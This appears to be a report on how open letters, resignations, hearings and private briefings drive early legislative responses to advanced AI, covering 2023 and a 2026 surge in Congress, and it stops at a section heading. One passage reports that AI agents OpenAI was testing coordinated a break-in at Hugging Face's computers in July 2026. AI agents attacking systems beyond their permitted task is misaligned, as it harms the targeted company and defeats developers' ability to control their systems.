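# How Meetings and Hearings Shape the First Government Responses to Advanced AI

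## The early phase of concern: what it is and who takes part

The early phase of concern is the period between the first expert warnings about a technology's danger that reach legislators and the first binding rules on that danger. People who understand a new technology well enough to see its dangers seldom have the power to restrict it, and most of the legislators and ministers who have that power cannot judge the dangers without help. Experts therefore warn them through open letters, newspaper interviews, private meetings and public hearings, though sometimes an accident makes the danger clear sooner. These exchanges became regular for advanced AI in 2023, especially for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Similar exchanges took place over atomic energy, medicines and cars decades earlier.

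A warning in a technical journal does not start the early phase of concern if no legislator hears about it. The phase ends only with a binding rule, meaning a statute, regulation or treaty obligation whose breach has legal consequences. A voluntary commitment, which is a public promise by companies that no court or regulator can enforce as law, does not end it, and neither does a law on a related subject. For example, a country that bans faked intimate images has made a rule about AI, but that rule does not address researchers' warnings about superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). Countries can be at different points at the same time, and in some cases the phase never ends because no binding rule is ever made.

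A typical case runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers who know the technology warn of a danger in papers, open letters or interviews.
2. Journalists and campaign groups carry the warning to the public, or an accident brings it home.
3. Researchers, campaigners and companies give briefings, which are private meetings with a legislator or staff that leave no public record.
4. A committee chair calls a hearing, a formal session at which witnesses testify and answer questions, usually in public.
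5. Legislators or ministers put forward proposals, and companies and critics try to change or stop them.
6. A government or legislature adopts the first rules, which may be voluntary before they are binding.

### Who does the work

Few people take part in all of this. Sabatier (1991), in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, reviewed the research on how governments make policy and concluded that researchers should study the "policy community", which consists of the officials, legislative staff, interest-group leaders, researchers and specialist reporters who follow one subject for years. Public opinion influences the general direction of policy, but it does not settle details such as whether the American air-quality limit for ozone should be 0.10 or 0.08 parts per million, which was disputed in the 1980s. Legislators outside the community tend to take their cues from people inside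 it.

This gives staffers more influence than their rank suggests. Staffers work for legislators and committees, researching issues, meeting outside groups and drafting bills. One who has read about a subject for three months may be the best-informed person in the office. Companies that come to the same office know their own products in detail and care a great deal about what a rule would cost them. Campaign groups bring public pressure and, often, draft text. Committee chairs and ministers decide what their committees and departments work on.

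Sabatier found that a single study rarely sways a major government decision unless it is excellent and comes from a source that all sides respect. Participants mostly use research to argue for their own side. More often, findings accumulate over a decade or longer and slowly change what decision-makers regard as serious. But his evidence came largely from established fields such as air pollution and airline regulation. A technology a few years old hardly has a policy community yet, so the first researchers and staffers to take it up may have more influence than those who follow. This is a conjecture that the record on AI can help test.

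### Congress and Parliament

Which of these people matters most depends on the legislature. Any member of the US Congress can introduce a bill, and members introduce thousands in every two-year term. Nearly all go to a committee, whose chair largely decides which ones get a hearing and a vote. Most bills go no further. The rest must pass both chambers in the same words, and ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes. A bill then needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The president cannot introduce a bill but can issue executive orders within powers that the law already grants.

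In the United Kingdom, the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, and ministers control most of its timetable. Most bills that become law are government bills, which civil servants prepare. Select committees question witnesses and publish reports, and the government must reply to these reports but need not follow them. Members outside the government can also introduce bills, but these get little time and rarely pass if ministers object. These members can always ask ministers to act, but they depend on ministers to do so. Hansard (1908), the record of parliamentary debates, reports that the MP Harold Cox asked John Burns, the minister responsible for local government, to consider banning from the highway any motor vehicle able to exceed fifteen miles an hour.

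A campaigner in Washington can seek help from many people, but many people can also block a bill. In London there are fewer people to approach, and once ministers are persuaded, the bill usually passes. Counting hearings in the two places as equivalent would be misleading, because an American chair who holds a hearing may also control whether the bill advances, while the chair of a select committee does not.

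### Problems, proposals and politics

The American political scientist John Kingdon asked why some issues win officials' attention and others, no less serious, do not. Birkland (2019) recounts in the conference draft *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that Kingdon based his answer on interviews with people in health and transport policy. Kingdon's 1984 book described three streams that run largely independently of one another. The problem stream holds the conditions competing for policymakers' notice. The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists may have worked out years before anybody asks for them. The politics stream consists of party strength, the wishes of interest groups and the national mood as politicians read it. Occasionally a policy window opens, and for a short period a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Kingdon used the term "policy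 entrepreneurs" for people who spend their time and money joining a favoured solution to a newly prominent problem.

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled oil along a coast that many Americans thought of as wilderness. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for years. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) credits the spill with breaking the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Legislators already had proposals before the spill but had lacked a reason to settle their differences.

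The spill was a focusing event, a sudden, visible incident that makes a known danger hard for politicians to ignore. Kingdon also used the term for a policymaker's personal experience or for a symbol that catches on, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Birkland limited it to sudden, fairly rare events at a particular time and place. They do harm or suggest harm to come, the harm falls on a definable area or community, and the public and policymakers learn of them almost simultaneously. He calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 doesn't fit this definition, because experts had expected a pandemic and it built up over months across the whole world. COVID-19 still took over the agenda of Congress, even though it wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's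 sense.

Attention to a problem does not always produce law. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts a policy idea as successful only once a government has chosen it over its rivals and formally adopted it. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on a subject this divisive, each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem and its own remedy. They also cite research suggesting that one-off events tend not to create opportunities for policy change, and that accumulated experience does so more often. Birkland points out that opponents of a rule can also benefit from delay, because it shifts the argument from the danger to what the rule would cost.

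Kingdon's account is very easy to apply backwards, by inferring whether there was a window from whether a law passed. Loose use of his terms makes this worse. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework and judged that only 334 really applied it. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that scholars share Kingdon's vocabulary but not his definitions. A workable remedy is to date the problem, the proposal and the political support separately, using records that people made before they knew the outcome.

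### How long the public stays interested

Policy windows close partly because people lose interest. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) calls this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divides it into five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public has not noticed it. The second stage is alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, often after a dramatic event, when politicians promise a quick solution. In the third, people realise that significant progress would be expensive and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the harm, as drivers do from the traffic that makes smog. In the fourth, intense public interest gradually declines as some people grow discouraged or bored, others prefer not to think about the problem, and a newer issue arrives. In the fifth, the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional attention,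 though most of the institutions founded during the enthusiasm survive.

Downs's example of such a survivor was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up early in its "War on Poverty" in the 1960s. When he wrote, poverty had slipped from the centre of public concern, yet the office was still running programmes, some of them successful, on far less money than a decisive reduction in poverty would have needed. (Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, so survival has its limits.)

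Downs relied on his own observation, not on measurement. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea on 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. They took the founding, replacement or closure of an agency as a sign of political attention. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during the height of public concern or just after it. Where they could compare the two periods, activity was on average 66 per cent greater after the peak decade than before it. The finding of peak decades is less impressive than it sounds, because any record divided into five decades has a busiest one. An even spread would put 20 per cent of the activity in each decade, and the busiest decade had 29 per cent for natural resources and 67 per cent for the environment.

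Peters and Hogwood also found that the order of the stages is ambiguous. The cost of a remedy often becomes clear only after a legislature has passed the law and officials have tried to carry it out. If the law comes first, the surge of concern produces an agency with staff and a budget, which remains after the public moves on. If people recognize the costs first, the surge may produce no agency at all. The legislature's timing therefore matters a good deal to anyone who wants a rule passed while people are still alarmed.

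Downs did not think that every problem goes through the cycle. The problems likely to do so harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and do not stay exciting for long. Superintelligence fits the first condition poorly, because nobody suffers from it yet and the harm that researchers fear would fall on everyone. It is an open question whether interest in such a danger fades in the same way.

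### Knowing too little, then acting too late

A new technology may at first do no visible harm. The Collingridge dilemma, central to David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that a technology is easiest to change when its effects are least known. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a passage that Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes. Once the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. The later difficulty is largely political. People and institutions arrange their lives around the technology, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct control. Collingridge advised favouring technologies and decisions that remain easy to correct.

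Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905) gave dust as the chief cause of feeling against the car in Britain, and in 1908 Harold Cox complained of dust and damaged road surfaces. By 1930 the main problem was road deaths. There were 7,300 that year, and still no driving test. Tes' *Wheels of change* calls the Road Traffic Act of 1930 the first serious attempt to get some control over traffic. By then Cox's limit of fifteen miles an hour had long been unrealistic, and the same Act abolished the general speed limit for private cars. When Tes published its article, yearly deaths had fallen to about 3,500, with twenty times as many cars on the road. People died because control came late, but the delay did not make the technology permanently uncontrollable.

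Together with Downs's cycle, this puts campaigners in an awkward position. The public usually isn't alarmed until it sees harm, and by then the technology has users, investors and employees who depend on it. Experts who speak early are trying to raise public concern while the technology is still easy to control. Because they have little evidence at that point, their opponents can object in good faith as well as out of self-interest.

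### Why the sequence may be wrong

Many political scientists distrust such tidy sequences. Sabatier wrote that the stages model of policymaking had "outlived its usefulness", in large part because it is not a causal theory and gives no reason why one stage should lead to the next. Howlett (2016) adds that such models can obscure how complex, chaotic and accidental policymaking often is.

The steps also don't always happen in order. Congress was already arguing over oil-spill bills before the Exxon Valdez spill made the public care, so the proposals came before the attention. After each American school shooting, the debate starts again from near the beginning. Sometimes a step hardly happens. Nisbet (2006) set out to explain why plant biotechnology stayed at a low level of controversy in the United States while much of the rest of the world argued over it. US regulators made their decisions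 about it without much public alarm.

Defenders of stage models make a modest claim for them. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Assessing the Stages Model*, a textbook chapter, says the model does not explain why things happen but recommends it as a practical way to organise a complicated process. This report uses the six steps in the same way, only as a description to test against cases. The test is whether a step leads to a change that would not have happened without it. For example, a legislator might take a new position after a briefing, or a bill might include a clause that a witness first suggested in testimony. If a government adopts rules without a hearing, or holds ten hearings and adopts no rules, the hearing probably matters less than its place in the list implies.

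## How researchers' warnings become a public issue

Few legislators can judge for themselves whether an AI system might escape its developers' control, so they judge a warning by who gives it, what that person gave up to speak, whether anything has already gone wrong and whether their voters care. Warnings about advanced AI began to meet these criteria in the United States in the spring of 2023, and did so again, more strongly, in the summer and autumn of 2026. Both times, legislators had started to act before some of the most prominent endorsements came.

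### What legislators go by

A legislator who can't follow the technical argument can still justify acting by citing a recognised authority. The best-known researchers warning about AI are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind today's systems. But Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, thinks the fear of extinction is badly mistaken, so a legislator who would rather do nothing can cite an equally eminent scientist.

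How much a person gives up to issue a warning also matters. Anyone can sign an open letter in a minute, so a signature doesn't show how worried the signer is. A researcher who resigns from a well-paid job or gives up equity (a share in the company's ownership) makes a sacrifice that a mildly worried person would probably refuse. Economists call this a costly signal. It is good evidence that the researcher is sincere, but not that the researcher is right. Warnings from company executives are harder to interpret. They seem to go against the company's interest, but critics say they advertise how powerful the product is.

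Journalists need new events to report, and the basic argument that people might be unable to control a superintelligence has changed little since 2014, so they cover the issue when something happens, such as a resignation or a break-in. Politicians then use letters from constituents and polls to judge how much staying silent might hurt them at the next election.

Constituents may have different dangers in mind than researchers do. When a reporter asked Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, about AI, he brought up the film *Terminator*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

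### Why earlier warnings moved few legislators

Famous people were warning about AI well before 2023. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and in December of that year the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before it did harm. Doug Ducey, then governor of Arizona, answered that he was surprised to hear a call for regulation before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Their exchange illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to control before its effects are known.

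Congress was paying attention to AI in those years. Senator Ted Cruz chaired a hearing on it in November 2016, and a law that took effect in January 2021 set up a national programme to coordinate AI research. Most of this effort aimed to promote the technology and keep the United States ahead of other countries. The warnings about extinction led to no comparable effort.

Early warnings about advanced AI drew little response from legislators, partly because they came mostly from people outside the field, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Many leading AI researchers were unconvinced. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. The early appeals also required little of legislators. The 2015 open letter on AI, signed by thousands of researchers and others,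 mainly called for more research on making AI safe and beneficial, which scientists could pursue without a new law.

The third reason is that legislators could not try the technology themselves until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023, two months before the first of the famous letters, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution on AI that he had ChatGPT write, and he said in the *New York Times* that AI "freaks me out". Kingdon counted a policymaker's personal experience as a kind of focusing event, and Lieu's looks like one.

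Musk's warnings provide a rough test of these explanations. He gave much the same warning in 2014, 2017 and 2023, and he was famous throughout, so fame alone cannot explain the different response in 2023. The effects of ChatGPT's release and of Hinton and Bengio speaking out are harder to separate, because both happened within about six months.

### Spring 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Bengio signed it, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Musk also signed, although he had incorporated an AI company of his own that month. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. If the laboratories would not agree, they wanted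 governments to impose a moratorium. No leading laboratory paused.

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75 and near retirement, so he had less to lose by leaving than a younger researcher would have. His warning mattered mainly because of his authority, since he had worked on neural networks for decades. He told the newspaper that part of him regretted his life's work.

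Two weeks later, on 16 May, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in the first widely noticed hearing on AI after ChatGPT's release. The statement on extinction risk followed on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

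The statement came too late to have led to the hearing, and the British government had also acted before it appeared. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and his office listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The pause letter, Hinton's departure and ChatGPT, which by then had tens of millions of users, all came early enough to have influenced both the hearing and the meeting. The statement may have made it more respectable for politicians to talk about extinction. In June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety, though his officials could well have been planning one before the statement appeared.

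Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, a rise of about 74 per cent. The total includes every mention of AI, whether in a speech about research funding or one about human extinction, so it does not show that legislators had taken up the researchers' warnings.

### July to September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human help) when they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hundreds of agents coordinated the attack, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by the *Hindustan Times*. Researchers had long warned that AI systems might act outside their developers' control, and they could now point to an attack on a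 named company.

The break-in fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and rare, and it harmed a particular company. But people learned about it in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, and detailed reports followed on 26 August. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation became public only in the second week of September, about eight weeks after the attack. Congress is normally away for most of August, which explains part of the delay.

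An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, between the attack and the detailed reports. It had no obvious effect on Congress. The main accounts of September's surge of interest attribute it to a resignation and the cyberattacks, and do not mention the letter. The phrase did catch on, and six weeks later Amodei gave an essay almost the same title.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher there. On Tuesday 8 September he wrote on X that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon gave up his equity when he left. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed him. Marks wrote that human extinction could come within the next few years.

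Coxon's claim was well suited to people who cannot assess AI research, because it described what AI developers believe. Other developers could confirm it at once, as Hubinger and Marks did. Neither had resigned, but both risked trouble with their employer. A legislator could accept that many insiders were frightened without judging whether their fear was justified.

Members of Congress responded very quickly. On Wednesday 9 September Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed a regulatory agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted urgent talks with China. Cruz, who had chaired the hearing in 2016, said on a daytime television programme, "This is scary stuff." Solender reported that by Friday dozens of members, most of them Democrats,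 had called for urgent action.

*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a Semafor report in which sources with knowledge of talks between three senators said Coxon's resignation was the main motive for an AI safety bill then under negotiation. If they were right, one researcher's resignation changed the senators' agenda within two days. But the sources were anonymous, and people trying to pass a bill have a reason to present it as an answer to public alarm.

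Some of the activity had also begun before Coxon spoke. Lieu and Representative Bill Foster had met Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, the week before to discuss a select committee on AI, the Hindustan Times reported. Lieu already had a bill to require a "kill switch", a means for people to shut down an AI system. California's legislature had passed a similar requirement two years earlier, but the governor vetoed it. In Kingdon's terms, the proposals were already in the policy stream. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, used Kingdon's vocabulary on 9 September: "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it."

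Coxon's resignation probably would not have had the same effect without the July break-in. When Coxon said that companies were building systems they would be unable to control, legislators could connect the warning with something that had already happened. The break-in alone had produced a slower and narrower response, mostly questions to OpenAI about what went wrong. The resignation gave reporters a person to interview and widened the subject from one company's security failure to the future of the technology. This reading rests on the order of events and a few anonymous sources, and Congress's return from its summer break could also be part of why the response sped up.

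Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, gave the *Wall Street Journal* a simpler explanation, that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. Silverman may well be right. Bengio and Russell had testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, but most members of Congress do not sit on it.

Coxon did not convince everyone. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Cruz and White House AI adviser David Sacks shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that fund liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. Giving up equity is strong evidence that someone isn't speaking for money, but weaker evidence that he doesn't belong to a movement, because committed activists make sacrifices too.

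Amodei published his essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on Saturday 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, that the companies should coordinate the pace of development, and that governments should cooperate worldwide. He committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Letting outsiders in means giving up some secrecy, which is a much bigger sacrifice than calling for a slowdown that all companies would join, at least until the others agree.

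The essay appeared four days after Coxon's post, when dozens of legislators had already spoken, so it could not have started the surge, just as the extinction statement could not have led to the 2023 Senate hearing. But an endorsement from the head of a leading company may have made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a lone alarmist.

Party leaders were much less affected than ordinary members. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, planned a vote on a bill about data centres (the large buildings full of computers that run AI) but showed no sign of a broader effort. The House had only four working days left before the November elections. Roll Call's headline, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), was still accurate on 15 September. When leaders control a chamber's timetable, dozens of alarmed members can make many statements in a week without getting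 a vote.

### What voters think, and how much they care

Polls in the same month found wide public support for caution. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults for the Associated Press between 24 and 28 September. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control. About a week earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the country had to stay ahead of China.

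These answers show what people prefer when an interviewer raises the subject, but not whether anyone would change a vote over it. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026) comes closer, because Americans name the country's most important problem in their own words. In both August and September 2026, 1 per cent named the advancement of computers and technology, the category closest to AI. Gallup dates the September survey to 1 September, a week before Coxon's post, so it shows little about how the public reacted to him.

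Answers to open questions like this are spread across many issues, so 1 per cent is not as low as it looks. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* describes an open-ended Pew survey in which government ethics came second only to the economy, although just 9 per cent of voters named it. AI ranks higher when pollsters supply a list. UA.News also mentions a September poll by Emerson College in which the regulation of AI ranked immediately behind immigration and petrol prices. Kishor Alo's *What Americans Fear Most* (2026, in Bengali) reports that 51.9 per cent of Americans in Chapman University's annual survey of fears were afraid that AI would harm politics, which ranked third after corrupt officials and a world war. The Emerson and Chapman results are cited second-hand, and people who fear something may not vote on it.

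AI ranked in the middle of the economic concerns in Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), which covers a survey of 5,062 adults that ended on 4 October. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 48 per cent for people being unable to find jobs, 73 per cent for the price of food and consumer goods, and 74 per cent for petrol and energy. Because the question was about the economy, the answers probably reflected fear of unemployment far more than fear of losing control of AI.

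*Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that, before the November elections, about eight in ten registered voters wanted the next Congress to make the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about seven in ten said the same of ending the war with Iran. In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), 84 per cent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote.

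Foster, however, told Politico that AI was consistently one of the top issues, if not the top one, that voters raised with him at home. He was campaigning for a select committee on AI at the time, and people who seek out their representative are not a cross-section of the public. Even so, a few constituents who keep raising the same subject can influence a member more than a large majority who agree with a pollster but vote on other issues, such as petrol prices.

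On this evidence, voters in 2026 were willing to let Congress restrict AI but did not punish it for waiting. The Gallup figure did not change between August and September, so the surge in Congress was probably not a response to a sudden change in voters' top concerns. Legislators seem to have reacted mainly to the press, insiders and one another, and much less to public pressure. Still, the public had been growing more wary for some time. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 70 per cent called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about the technology, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and a larger share than in past years thought it did more harm than good.

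### Attention after October 2026

The elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers. In an NBC News exit poll cited in MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This suggests that AI mattered to many voters, but the question combined AI with data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, people oppose data centres because of electricity bills, noise and other local effects as well as AI itself. In another poll, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 72 per cent opposed a data centre in their own community. A politician could satisfy many of these voters with a rule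 about electricity prices, without restricting the development of superintelligence.

In Congress, concern about catastrophic risk had spread well beyond a few members. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) examined public statements about existential risk from AI by members of the incoming Congress. As of 19 November, he counted 42 of 100 senators and 120 of 435 representatives who had made statements that took catastrophic risk seriously, though making such a statement is much easier than casting a vote. Amram had Claude grade the statements, then checked nearly all of the senators himself but checked the House less thoroughly. There is no matching count from before September, so the figures cannot show how many members Coxon won over.

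The interest had not faded by early December. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that several bills and drafts were circulating without agreement on their central ideas, and that President Trump was still hostile to anything that might hold the industry back. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to treat AI development as a national emergency. A new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development. Nat Purser, who lobbies for compulsory audits of AI companies, was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and several states had passed their own laws.

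Three months is too short to test Downs's prediction that interest fades once people see what a remedy would cost. Congress had not yet chosen a remedy, so nobody had been asked to pay for one. Many Democrats had also put the subject off until 2027, when they would control the timetable, which gave them a reason to keep talking about it until then. Some of the attention in December was due to a different danger. That week's hearings with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, were about whether advanced chips could have reached China, and Congress could tighten controls on chip exports without limiting what American companies build.

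## Private briefings for legislators and their staff

If Sam Silverman was right, most members of Congress had never heard from an AI researcher when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. A few people had been trying to change that since 2023 by asking politicians and their staff for meetings. Briefings leave no public record, so nearly all the evidence about them comes from the people who give them, two of whom have published detailed accounts with numbers.

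In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus (a pseudonym) had in May and June 2023 while working for the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Leticia García Martínez leads the parliamentary work of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. Her *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) covers her meetings with British lawmakers up to May 2025. A sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, updates the count to February 2026.

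### From cold email to follow-up

A briefing usually starts with a cold email. Orpheus wrote to staffers who handled technology policy, with a line or two about the Center for AI Safety and a mention of the reply it was preparing to a government consultation on AI. Enough of them answered to fill two months with briefings. García Martínez at first looked for parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI, but that was slow, so she began writing to others as well. She also followed up with anyone who did not answer. She reports that nobody was angry about the follow-ups and that some thanked her.

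In Washington, a visitor normally meets a staffer rather than the member of Congress. A typical congressional office has, in descending order of rank, a chief of staff, a legislative director, legislative assistants and legislative correspondents. Orpheus mostly met assistants and correspondents, and the meetings led to introductions to only two members of Congress. In Britain, parliamentarians themselves attended 126 of García Martínez's 140 first briefings.

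Her briefings last about 45 minutes. She hands over the 2023 extinction statement and lets the parliamentarian read the names. She avoids opening with the claim that AI could cause human extinction, because the listener would ask how, and she does not think a policy adviser has the authority to make that case alone. She then explains why the signatories are worried, starting with how developers train AI systems on data and do not fully understand how the resulting systems work. She points out that the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft must show their products are safe before the public uses them. She also brings newspaper articles, which people often ask to keep, and results from a ControlAI poll with YouGov, in which 87 per cent wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release.

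Many of the questions are basic. Orpheus and hath mention staffers who asked what a large language model was and how many companies built the most advanced ones. Others asked what to do about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without losing to China. Some British parliamentarians suspected that company chiefs were exaggerating the danger to attract investors. Another parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk: "That is what boards are for!" A staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and that even those weren't very good.

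Briefings eventually lead to a request from one side or the other. García Martínez asks parliamentarians to sign a public statement. One of them interrupted her to say that he or she could go home very aware of the problem and still not know what to do, and since then she has raised the next steps earlier. The staffers in Washington often asked Orpheus for a draft bill. Orpheus had only a consultation reply of more than 20 pages, and later concluded that a one-page summary and a short text written like a bill would have been far more useful. A visitor who has to write a proposal after the meeting may return with it after Kingdon's policy window has closed.

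According to both accounts, legislators and staffers are courteous to visitors and hardly ever say that a meeting wasted their time, so their politeness is very weak evidence of interest. Orpheus took it as a real sign of interest when a staffer sent over a draft the office was working on, asked further questions later or made an introduction to a colleague, which only a minority did. García Martínez looks above all for signatures, but also for introductions and offers to host an event in Parliament. These actions are better evidence than politeness because they all take some time or put some reputation at stake.

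Orpheus sent the finished consultation reply to everyone and a personal message to the most promising contacts. García Martínez had more than 150 meetings, which leaves a little over ten as follow-ups. For most of the people she briefed, a single conversation of less than an hour was probably their longest ever about the loss of control over AI.

### Why small offices depend on visitors

A British MP typically has three to five staffers, according to García Martínez, and many of them spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly meaning they sometimes used ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting a speech.

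Congressional offices are larger, but AI was one of about a hundred priorities for the staffers Orpheus met. In December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, a pseudonymous American advocate whom García Martínez quotes met with at least five offices, some on the Judiciary Committee. People there were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

The Congressional Research Service writes impartial reports for members of Congress, and the House of Commons Library does the same for British MPs. Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment until it ended the office's funding in 1995. But a legislator's staff still have to find a report, read it and work out what it means for the legislator, and impartial advisers do not recommend policies. A visitor summarizes the issue, answers questions on the spot and recommends what to do next.

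An office in this position is likely to hear from whoever has the money or conviction to visit. Several parliamentarians and staffers told García Martínez that technology companies often came to talk about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. She also has an interest, since her job is to win support for restrictions. A member may end up reasonably well informed, but only if both sides get a meeting.

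### What the Washington meetings found

About a tenth of the offices told Orpheus that they were considering introducing a bill on AI or playing a central part in someone else's. If each meeting was with a different office, that is five to seven of the 535 offices in the House and Senate. Orpheus counted about four staffers who cared a great deal about extinction and were well placed to help a bill advance.

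Most of the others did not dismiss the danger, which surprised Orpheus. Some said they were already quite worried about AI systems like Skynet, the rogue computer network in the *Terminator* films. They were glad somebody was working on the problem but didn't plan to work on it themselves. Since so many staffers were already worried but not planning to act, persuading a few more that the risk was real would probably not have produced many bills.

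The offices that were considering legislation told Orpheus that their member was already very interested. The meetings seem to have revealed existing interest more than they created it. Orpheus similarly thought that most of the benefit came from finding sympathetic staffers and getting to know them. This helps campaigners learn whom to call when they want a bill passed, but it is little evidence that briefings change minds.

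The timing makes the effect even harder to isolate. Altman's testimony and the extinction statement came in the same weeks, so staffers were hearing about AI from many sources. Orpheus thought it would have been impossible to get so many meetings on another subject. Orpheus also presented loss of control as one of several security threats, and later regretted not emphasizing it more, so staffers who agreed that AI was a security problem did not necessarily agree with the warnings about superintelligence.

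### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

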